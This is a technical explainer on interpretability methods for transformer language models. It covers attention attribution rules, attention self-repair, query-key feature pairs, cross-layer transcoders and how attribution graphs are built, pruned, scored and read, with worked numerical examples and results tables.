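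$$R(x_k) = \sum_q \frac{x_k\,A_{qk}}{\sum_{k'} x_{k'}\,A_{qk'}}\; R(o_q)$$

No relevance reaches the queries or keys. A conservation check can't reveal this omission, because the values receive all the relevance and the total is unchanged.

In the earlier example with heads A and B, patching the edge from A to B's query changed the metric by −0.6, but with frozen attention this edge scores exactly zero. The heads in the indirect-object circuit that steer the name movers away from the repeated name also score zero. A frozen trace leads from the answer "Anna" to a name mover head and then to the token "Anna". It shows where the name came from, but not why the head attended to "Anna" instead of "Mark".

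Attribution graphs, which trace a prompt through learned features, usually freeze the attention weights to keep their edges linear, so they miss influence that passes through changes in those weights. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built the original version in *Circuit Tracing*. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for making these graphs, still freezes the weights and lists attention attribution as an important next step.

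### Relevance through the softmax

AttnLRP does send relevance to the queries and keys. The half that it assigns to the attention weights passes back through the softmax. For one query position, let $s_j$ be the weight on position $j$ and $a_j$ its score. The rule is

$$R_{a_j} = a_j\Big(R_{s_j} - s_j \sum_k R_{s_k}\Big)$$

This step does not conserve relevance. For example, two positions with scores of 2 and 0 have weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the weights have relevances of 1 and 0, the scores receive 0.24 and 0, so about three quarters of the relevance is lost. If the weights have relevances of 1 and −1, the scores receive 2 and 0, so the total rises from 0 to 2.

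Arras et al. defend the rule by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias. Even when every score is zero, the softmax produces nonzero weights, so part of its output does not come from the scores. The formula shows that the softmax step is not locally conservative, although You et al. describe AttnLRP's rules that way.

Arras and colleagues also prove that the rule is identical to gradient times input. AttnLRP therefore uses the ordinary softmax gradient, like attribution patching and RelP, and shares their problems wherever that gradient is misleading.

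### Two tests on BERT

You et al. compared AttnLRP with frozen attention on BERT-base, a 12-layer model they used to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The reviews came from SST, which contains short texts, and IMDB, which contains much longer ones. Their main reference was the leave-one-out effect, the change in the predicted class's logit when they masked a single token. They correlated these effects with each method's token scores.

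They also ran deletion tests, which progressively remove tokens in order of score. The prediction should fall quickly when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first, and be preserved when the lowest-scoring ones are. The gap between the prediction curves for the two orders summarises how well a method separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

| Dataset and scores | Correlation with leave-one-out | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Gap |
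|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| SST, frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| SST, exact leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | −2.64 | 3.72 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, frozen attention | 0.26 | −3.02 | 3.73 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, exact leave-one-out | 1.00 | −0.94 | 2.20 | 3.14 |

Frozen attention agreed much better with leave-one-out on SST but hardly better on IMDB. You et al. write that frozen attention lags behind AttnLRP on deletion tests, but their results show this only on SST, where AttnLRP had the larger gap. Frozen attention had the larger gap on IMDB.

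The two tests measure different things. Suppose a review calls a film "dull and boring". Masking either adjective barely changes the model's output because the other remains, so both have small leave-one-out effects. A deletion test removes many tokens together, so a method does well if it ranks both adjectives near the top. This may be why the exact leave-one-out scores did poorly on IMDB, with a gap less than half that of either approximation. The test's design may also have contributed, because You and colleagues deleted IMDB tokens in blocks of 16 but measured leave-one-out effects one token at a time.

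To locate the error, they froze attention in some layers and used AttnLRP in the others. On SST, freezing only the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the result for freezing all twelve. Freezing only the first six raised it to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule introduces the most error in middle and late layers. The IMDB results support only part of this conclusion. Freezing late layers widened the gap in the deletion test, but freezing only the last three lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.21, while freezing the first nine raised it to 0.30.

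It is surprising that freezing ever helps, since masking a token changes the attention weights that freezing holds constant. On SST, ignoring that change evidently worked better than estimating it with the softmax gradient. You et al. suggest that when several scores are large but similar, the gradient carries little information about the effect of removing one input. However, freezing also sends all the relevance to the values instead of half, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the softmax. Arras et al. tested whether methods rank a verb's subject highly, and AttnLRP did better on the same BERT architecture.

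### Attention self-repair

The problem with the two adjectives also occurs inside a single head. Edin and colleagues call it attention self-repair and illustrate it with a head whose weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and whose values are (1, 1, 0), so it outputs 1. Removing either of the first two scores moves all the weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

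Patching one score at a time therefore finds no effect, and the gradient finds none either. Let $z$ be the model output and $g_k = \partial z/\partial s_k$ its slope with respect to the weight on position $k$. Raising the score $a_j$ increases its own weight at a rate of $s_j(1-s_j)$ and reduces every other weight at a rate of $s_j s_k$, because the weights must sum to one. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1-s_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k\neq j} s_j s_k\, g_k = s_j\,(g_j - \bar g), \qquad \bar g = \sum_k s_k\, g_k$$

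The slope depends on how much better position $j$ is for the output than the weighted average of everything the head reads. In the example, the first two positions have $g = 1$ and the average is also 1, so both slopes are zero. In a real model, the weights on other positions are never exactly zero and the values are rarely identical, so the slopes are small but not zero.

Self-repair differs from the saturated attention that AtP\* corrects for, where patching a score has a large effect that the gradient misses. Under self-repair, the effect of patching a single score is close to zero even when calculated exactly, and only changing several scores together reveals that the head matters.

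Edin and colleagues searched for self-repair in language models by looking at the 1% of attention weights that mattered most to the output. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the slopes $g$ of all such positions were nearly equal. Every input contained cases, and the average number ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. These counts are hard to interpret without a total to compare them with. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, has 512 heads, so it produces about 172,000 sets of attention weights for a prompt of 336 tokens, the average length in one of their datasets.

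### A flatter softmax in the backward pass

Edin and colleagues' GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it divides every score by 2 before recomputing the softmax (a temperature of 2) and uses the resulting weights to calculate the gradient. This shrinks large weights and enlarges small ones. The positions that share the same value then have less of the total weight, so $\bar g$ moves away from $g_j$ and the gradient no longer cancels.

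Changing the example's weights to (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) while keeping the same values shows the effect. The output is then 0.99, and at temperature 2 the weights become about (0.467, 0.467, 0.066). The table compares the estimates when one or both of the large scores fall by 3.9 to match the third.

| Scores lowered | Exact drop in output | Ordinary gradient | Gradient at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
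| First only | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.121 |
| First and second | 0.323 | 0.039 | 0.242 |

The estimates in the last column come from putting the flattened weights into the formula above. The exact derivative also includes a factor of one half for the temperature, which would halve both estimates. With or without that factor, the modified gradient comes much closer to the joint effect and greatly overestimates the single effect.

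Edin and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B with prompts from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In the cases they had identified as self-repair, they removed the two largest attention scores separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, and the modified gradient matched the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did. This confirms that the change works as intended, but only in cases chosen for redundancy. The test doesn't measure how much the change distorts heads that read different information from each position.

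Other evidence for the temperature change is mixed. In the removal experiment, it was on average the least important of GIM's three modifications. When Edin and colleagues added only this change to attribution patching, average comprehensiveness over the six datasets, calculated from the published scores, rose from 0.35 to 0.42 for Llama 3.2 1B but fell from 0.46 to 0.35 for Llama 3.2 3B. They found no temperature that was best in every case, and very high ones made the results worse. They chose a temperature of 2 based on results for Gemma 2 2B on two of the evaluation datasets.

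Edin and colleagues themselves ask whether a gradient should estimate the joint effect at all. They compare self-repair to a firing squad, an example from Judea Pearl's work on causality. If two soldiers each fire a fatal shot, stopping only one doesn't save the victim, so testing them separately makes it look as if neither caused the death. They conclude that a gradient should estimate the joint effect when the intervention would change several interacting scores, and the individual effect otherwise. GIM always assumes that several interacting scores would change, which they call naive. The number of paths from an early component to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth, so it is hard to work out which scores a given intervention would change.

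Which estimate is better depends partly on which input to the head changes and partly on the purpose of the attribution. All of a position's attention scores use the same query, so patching the query can easily move two redundant scores together. Patching the key at one earlier position changes only one of those scores, and the ordinary gradient is the better estimate in that case. If the goal is to match patching results, a redundant score should get little credit, but a faithful circuit must include at least one of the two.

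### Explaining a score by pairs of features

A better gradient for the softmax can show that a query matters, but not what the head was matching. At Anthropic, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break down the attention score itself. A sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at the query position as a sum of features with directions $u_i$ and activations $f_i$, plus a bias and an error. It does the same at the key position, with activations $h_j$. Because the score is a product of the two streams, it expands into one term for every pair of features:

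$$a_{qk} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} f_i\, h_j\;u_i^\top W_{QK}\,u_j \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Here $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and the formula leaves out the constant $\sqrt{d}$. The terms sum exactly to the score. Rotary position encodings, which many current models use, make the matrix depend on the two positions, but the same approach still works.

To use this in an attribution graph, we also need to know which heads carry each edge. That is difficult when two features are many layers apart. With 12 heads per layer, a signal crossing five layers can go through any head or bypass them all at each layer, which gives $13^5$, or 371,293, possible sequences. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features in the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge then passes through at most one head at a time, and the contribution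 of head $h$ is

$$f_s\, f_t\,\big(u_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, u_s\big)\, A^{h}_{ts}$$

for a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$. They call these contributions head loadings. The disadvantage of this design is that the MLPs are no longer linear in the graph, so an attribution through them may hold only for the particular prompt.

The paper applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally, then breaks off in its second sentence just after the word "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The older type of graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows only that the model copied the name. The pairs of features show that the heads attend to that token both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. An earlier step attaches this information to the token "Sally". In that step, heads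 match a "first name" feature in the query with a feature in the key for titles such as "Aunt".

Kamath and colleagues checked the explanation by intervening on 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on the "Sally" token, but only where it entered the attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate when their patterns aren't frozen, which would be self-repair across heads instead of within one.

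Another example shows more clearly what frozen attention misses. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the graph leads back to fairly similar features on "banana", which do not explain the different answers. The difference is in which heads attend to "banana". One group does so when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Pairs of colour and banana features raise the attention scores in one group and lower them in the other. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

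Kamath and colleagues present selected case studies on one model and do not report how often the method succeeds. The method also depends on the quality of the features. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found heads that attend to a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid how the model computed that feature.

Other researchers look for simpler descriptions of the same interactions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns pairs of features into rules, in which a feature at an earlier position and one at the current position make an output feature more or less likely. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for small subspaces, including some for categories of meaning, in which a query and key must align to produce a high attention score.

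These pairwise terms describe a position's score before the softmax, but the attention weight on that position also depends on the scores of every other position. A head may attend to "Sally" because that token matches well or because something lowers the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues also calculate the negative terms at those other positions, but must still find the important ones by inspection.

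## Attribution graphs built on a replacement model

Holding the attention weights and the normalisation scale constant makes most of a transformer linear for a given prompt, but the MLPs remain nonlinear. Relevance patching handles the MLPs by changing their slopes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) instead replaces them with a sparse network of interpretable features and traces influence from feature to feature. The resulting attribution graph describes how the model arrived at one output for one prompt.

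Attribution graphs of this kind use transcoder features as nodes. A transcoder feature reads an MLP's input and writes to its output, so the nonlinear step happens inside a node and the edges stay linear. Sparse-autoencoder features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated concepts, but they describe only what an activation contains. Tracing from one such feature to another in a later layer would still require going through the MLPs in between.

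### Training the transcoder

A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of the MLP there. The feature activations and the reconstructed output are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

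JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Each feature has one encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, summed over the layers, plus a penalty on active features:

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

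The norm covers all of a feature's decoder vectors together. Because the tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds about the same amount to the penalty however large its activation is. The penalty therefore mostly limits how many features are active and does less to shrink their activations.

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features and an average of 235 active per token had an error of 21.7%. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the open model Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours.

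Adding features reduces the error only slowly. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs of several sizes on Qwen3-8B-Base and found that doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. They tested only a fourfold range of sizes, so this extrapolation is uncertain, but any practical transcoder will probably leave a sizeable error.

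### An exact copy for one prompt

Replacing every MLP output with its reconstruction gives a replacement model that can run on its own. The best replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on about half of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by keeping only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, so errors build up with depth.

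A copy that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs.
2. Compute the feature activations from this run and reconstruct each MLP output.
3. Subtract each reconstruction from the real output and add the difference back as a constant. This constant is an error node, and there is one for each layer and token position.
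4. Hold the recorded attention weights and divisors constant.

The local model reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt, but step 3 guarantees this for any transcoder. The match would be exact even with an untrained transcoder, where the error nodes would account for almost all of the computation, so it is not evidence that the features are right. The match also holds only for that prompt because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the error terms are specific to the input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

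### The weight of an edge

The graph has four kinds of nodes: token embeddings, active features, error nodes and output logits. Embeddings and error nodes have only outgoing edges. For a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer $\ell_t$, the edge weight is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

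Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is its decoder vector for writing to layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the target's encoder vector. The frozen Jacobian $J$ contains the derivatives of the residual stream where the target reads with respect to the residual stream where the source writes. It includes only the residual connections and the attention heads, with attention weights fixed at their recorded values. The sum is over layers because a cross-layer feature can reach the target through each layer it writes to.

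Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2 and decoder vectors $(1, 0)$ at one layer and $(0.5, 1)$ at the next. The target feature reads from the same token position a layer later, with encoder vector $(0.6, 0.2)$, and the frozen normalisation divides the residual stream by 2. If we ignore attention, the decoder vectors sum to $(1.5, 1)$, and the dot product of this sum with the encoder vector is 1.1. Multiplying by the activation and dividing by the normalisation scale gives an edge weight of 1.1. To reach a target at a later position, the signal must pass through at least one attention head, which multiplies it by the recorded attention weight and the head's value and output matrices.

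The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation $h_t$, the number that enters JumpReLU:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

This follows because the residual stream is a sum. In the local model, each MLP output is a sum of decoder vectors multiplied by their activations, plus an error. With frozen weights, each attention output is a fixed linear function of the stream at earlier positions, so it is the same kind of sum. The encoder's dot product can therefore be applied to each term separately. If the feature is active, its activation equals $h_t$, so the edges account for all of it. Transcoders with bias vectors, such as those Draye and colleagues train with CLT-Forge, add constant terms that don't come from any earlier feature.

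Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same kind of backward pass as an attribution graph, but it starts from the metric and continues through the MLPs. An attribution graph's backward pass starts from one node's encoder vector and stops at the features that feed it. Using a transcoder removes two of the choices that relevance propagation requires. For an active JumpReLU feature, the slope and the ratio of output to input are both 1, so the identity rule and the gradient give the same result. The path also has no gated product, so the half rule isn't needed.

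The scores still differ because an attribution graph, like layer-wise target propagation, multiplies by the activation itself rather than by its change between two prompts. A feature for "this is a maths problem" can therefore have strong edges even if it would be just as active for a problem with a different answer.

An attribution graph also takes more computation than RelP, which needs only one backward pass. Computing the weights between connected nodes takes one backward pass per target node, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the logits and first compute the inputs to the most influential features found so far. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the graphs include only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes.

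### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, we need a measure of how much each node affects the output through all paths together. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide by the total for the target node, so that the inputs of each node sum to 1:

$$\hat A_{vu} = \frac{|A_{u\to v}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{u'\to v}|}, \qquad B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \dots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I$$

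The strength of a path is the product of its normalised edge weights, and $B_{vu}$ is the sum of the strengths of all paths from $u$ to $v$. This sum has finitely many terms because edges only run forward.

In a small example graph, the logit receives 0.6 of its input from a feature F, 0.3 from a token embedding E and 0.1 from an error node. F receives 0.8 of its input from E and 0.2 from another error node.

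| Node | Paths to the logit | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding E | 0.3 directly, 0.6 × 0.8 through F | 0.78 |
| Feature F | 0.6 directly | 0.60 |
| Error node that feeds F | 0.6 × 0.2 through F | 0.12 |
| Error node that feeds the logit | 0.1 directly | 0.10 |

E has more total influence than F, although its direct edge is only half as strong as F's. The influences of E and the two error nodes sum to 1 because every path must start at an embedding or an error. F's influence is not part of that total, since F only passes on what it receives.

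Because influence is calculated from absolute values, it measures how much a node is involved, regardless of whether the node supports or opposes the answer. For example, if a feature receives +6 from one node and −5 from another, its pre-activation is 1, but the two nodes have normalised weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

The algorithm prunes nodes first, then edges. It ranks nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by its normalised weight times the influence of its target, and keeps the top edges that together account for about 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. The documentation for the open-source package circuit-tracer, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, gives the same two values as defaults.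 By default, the package also traces only the most likely output tokens, stopping when their probabilities add up to 95%.

These settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. For one acronym prompt, the graph completeness score (defined below) measures how much explanation the smaller graphs lose, treating pruned nodes as errors.

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Graph completeness |
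|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Two scores for a graph

An error node is a dead end, because it has no inputs and no interpretation. Two scores measure how much of a graph avoids such nodes. The replacement score is the share of the logit's influence that starts at the token embeddings and passes only through features:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{embeddings}} B_{te}$$

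where $t$ is the target logit. In the small graph this is 0.78, the influence of the only embedding.

Graph completeness looks at one step at a time. For each node $v$ with inputs, let $f_v$ be the share of its input that comes from features or embeddings. The score is the average of $f_v$, weighted by the node's influence on the logit, with a weight of 1 for the logit itself:

$$\text{graph completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{tv}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{tv}} = \frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.6} = 0.8625$$

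Graph completeness, which is best at 1, is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit under ablation, which is best at 0. Both graph scores describe the local replacement model and are computed without intervening on the original model.

The replacement score falls with each step in a path. If each node on a path gets 90% of its input from features, graph completeness stays at 0.9 however long the path is, but the share left after ten steps is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. This matters when comparing the two types of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues report the following scores for pruned graphs of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone".

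| Transcoder | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The large difference in the second column may come almost entirely from path length. On another prompt, the average path from embedding to logit had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$, close to the observed values. This check is rough because the scores and path lengths come from different prompts, but it suggests that the CLT's features explain each step about as well as per-layer features and need fewer steps.

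The number of active features also affects the scores. Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs on 100 prompts. One used JumpReLU, and the other three kept a fixed number of the strongest features in each layer, in each training batch, or across all layers for a single token.

| Features kept | Active per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above a threshold (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
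| Strongest in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Strongest in each batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Strongest across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Zhuo and colleagues' own method, selecting across layers, did best on both scores with 20% fewer active features than JumpReLU. They attribute this to better reconstruction, but the other three rows do not fit that explanation well, because their replacement scores rise as reconstruction gets worse. They explain JumpReLU's second place by its larger number of active features, which provide more paths for influence.

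Reconstruction error is therefore an imperfect proxy for the quality of a graph, although training minimises it. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly, but got unstable, noisy results.

The number of features affects the replacement score. If every neuron of the original MLPs is a node, the error nodes are empty and the score is 1.0, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes. That paper builds attribution graphs from neurons using RelP and compares them with transcoder graphs at the same number of active nodes. In the practical range of 10 to 100 active nodes, the published Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features did not.

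Scores from different sets of prompts aren't comparable either. CLT-Forge reached a replacement score of about 0.8 and a graph completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, well above the values Zhuo and colleagues reported for Qwen3-8B-Base, but they had removed easily predicted tokens. Prompt length may also matter. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), whose features summarise whole turns of a conversation, both scores rose as conversations grew from two turns to six. The paper suggests possible explanations, such as computation spreading over more feature nodes, but does not test them.

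### Reading a graph by hand

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues simplify it further by grouping features that have a similar role into supernodes. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three of its features respond to different forms of the word "Digital". They group these features into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same later features.

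The simplified graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying the word's first letter, and these promote a "say DAG" feature and the output. "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns, which the graph holds constant.

The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average over the target features. Each target feature contributes the sum of the normalised edges it receives from the source group, and features that get more of their input from outside their own group have more weight. This prevents features that mainly activate each other from dominating the average.

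Supernodes are necessary partly because transcoders split a concept into many specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder therefore tends to reduce the error nodes but increase the number of features that need grouping.

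Grouping depends on the researcher's judgement and loses information. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their edges, but neither method could produce all the groups they needed. They also chose not to score the final diagrams, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem". The replacement and completeness scores therefore apply to the larger graph, not to the diagram that readers usually see.

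*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates part of the interpretation of a finished graph. It uses additional prompts to probe the graph's features, then clusters the features into labelled supernodes that standard graph viewers can display. It does not change how the edges are computed, so any error in the graph carries over to the supernodes.

Addition is easier to interpret because researchers can run every problem with two numbers below 100 and see exactly which ones activate a feature. For "calc: 36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has three routes. One computes the last digit, and the other two estimate the size of the sum at different levels of precision. They combine in features for a sum of 95.

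Between the features for the two numbers and those for their sum are "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The additive edges explain why such a step is needed. If a feature receives separate contributions from the two numbers, its pre-activation has the form $h(x, y) = p(x) + q(y)$, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature that is above its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be above it for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and an earlier step must combine the digits.

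### One layer or all layers

Per-layer transcoders often produce chains of nearly identical features. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The CLT replaces this chain with features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers. Ameisen and colleagues link such chains to the norm of the residual stream, which grows with depth in many models. Normalisation then shrinks older information, so the model has to keep amplifying information that later layers still use.

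Collapsing a chain makes a graph easier to read and reduces the risk that one missing feature cuts the trace off from everything before it. However, a CLT can remove steps that the model takes. In the same example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If this interaction also happens in the model, the CLT graph misrepresents the mechanism.

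Zhuo and colleagues' results give a reason to take this risk seriously. When their transcoder could distribute its 360 active features freely across layers, it used an average of 14.4 in layer 16 and only 0.9 in the last layer, 36. They explain that features in earlier layers partly reconstruct the outputs of the last layers. The model's last MLP computes its output from its own input, but the graph attributes much of that output to features from earlier layers.

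A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has, on average, roughly half as many decoder vectors per feature as the model has layers, whereas a per-layer transcoder has one. But a CLT needs fewer features for the same quality, so the difference in compute is smaller than the architecture suggests. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs were as good as per-layer transcoders or better when trained with the same amount of compute.

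### What the active features leave out

Error nodes can hide the entire mechanism on unusual text. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so the trace from the refusal stops there. Transcoders probably reconstruct such text badly because their training data contained little of it.

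A graph also contains only active features, although inactive ones can matter just as much. When Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises a famous name, features for known people suppress features for "can't answer". The suppressed features have zero activation, so the graph omits them by default. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features active in at least one of the two. Unlike the basic method, this approach requires a counterfactual prompt.

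An attribution graph describes one prompt, but each edge depends partly on a virtual weight between its two features that is the same for every prompt. This weight is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors at the layers in between. Many virtual weights have no effect in practice, because millions of features share the same residual stream and some pairs are never active together. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that never occurred together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

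Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ between source $i$ and target $j$ by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{ij}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

With this correction, more of the top connections make sense. But it also hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches off another is never active at the same time as it.

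### Open tools and other types of model

Anthropic did not release the transcoders or training code for its own models, but it did publish circuit-tracer, a library that two of its research fellows wrote for making the graphs. In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe a single pipeline for finding, displaying and intervening on feature circuits. The library works with existing transcoders for open models, including per-layer ones for Qwen3 up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 up to 27 billion, and cross-layer ones for GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B have both types, so researchers can compare them on the same prompt. The website Neuronpedia runs the library, so visitors can type in a prompt and get a graph within seconds. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reports that users had already made almost 5,000 graphs.

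CLT-Forge covers the earlier step of training the transcoder. The main obstacle is the volume of data, because a CLT needs the activations of every layer at once. For 300 million tokens of Llama 3.2 1B, these activations take up about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues reduce this to about 4 terabytes by storing each number in 8 bits and compressing the files, which introduces a 12.5% error in the stored activations. They also split the features among GPUs instead of giving each GPU a full copy of the transcoder. With eight H100 GPUs, they trained a CLT with about a million features in 17 hours. The library then collects the text that activates each feature most strongly, uses a language model to describe the features, and passes the transcoder to circuit-tracer to compute the graphs.

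The method requires a model with MLPs and a residual stream, but the model doesn't have to be text-only. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. The paper uses per-layer transcoders trained on a purpose-built dataset, and the edge formula is the same except that each feature has only one decoder vector. Human experts still derived the final circuits from the graphs.

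Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps, need more adaptation because the computation changes from step to step. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds transcoders and local replacement models for the image generators FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. As generation progressed, attribution shifted from the part of the network that processes text to the part that processes the image. The paper also used the graphs to choose features for changing a model's default colour for an object. On Stable Diffusion, this worked more often and destroyed the object less often than choosing features that were active together, but it still destroyed a third of the objects.

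## Testing attribution graphs by intervention

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, and the original model may reach the same answer by different steps. The two models' outputs match exactly on the traced prompt, but the error nodes guarantee that match, so it can't rule out this possibility. A transcoder is trained to predict each MLP's output, but its training doesn't force it to compute that output by the same mechanism. Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could behave differently from the MLPs on other inputs.

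Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and treated each graph as a hypothesis to test in the original model. A typical hypothesis is that feature A activates feature B, which raises the logit of some token. If so, suppressing A should weaken B and lower that logit, while features on other paths should stay roughly the same.

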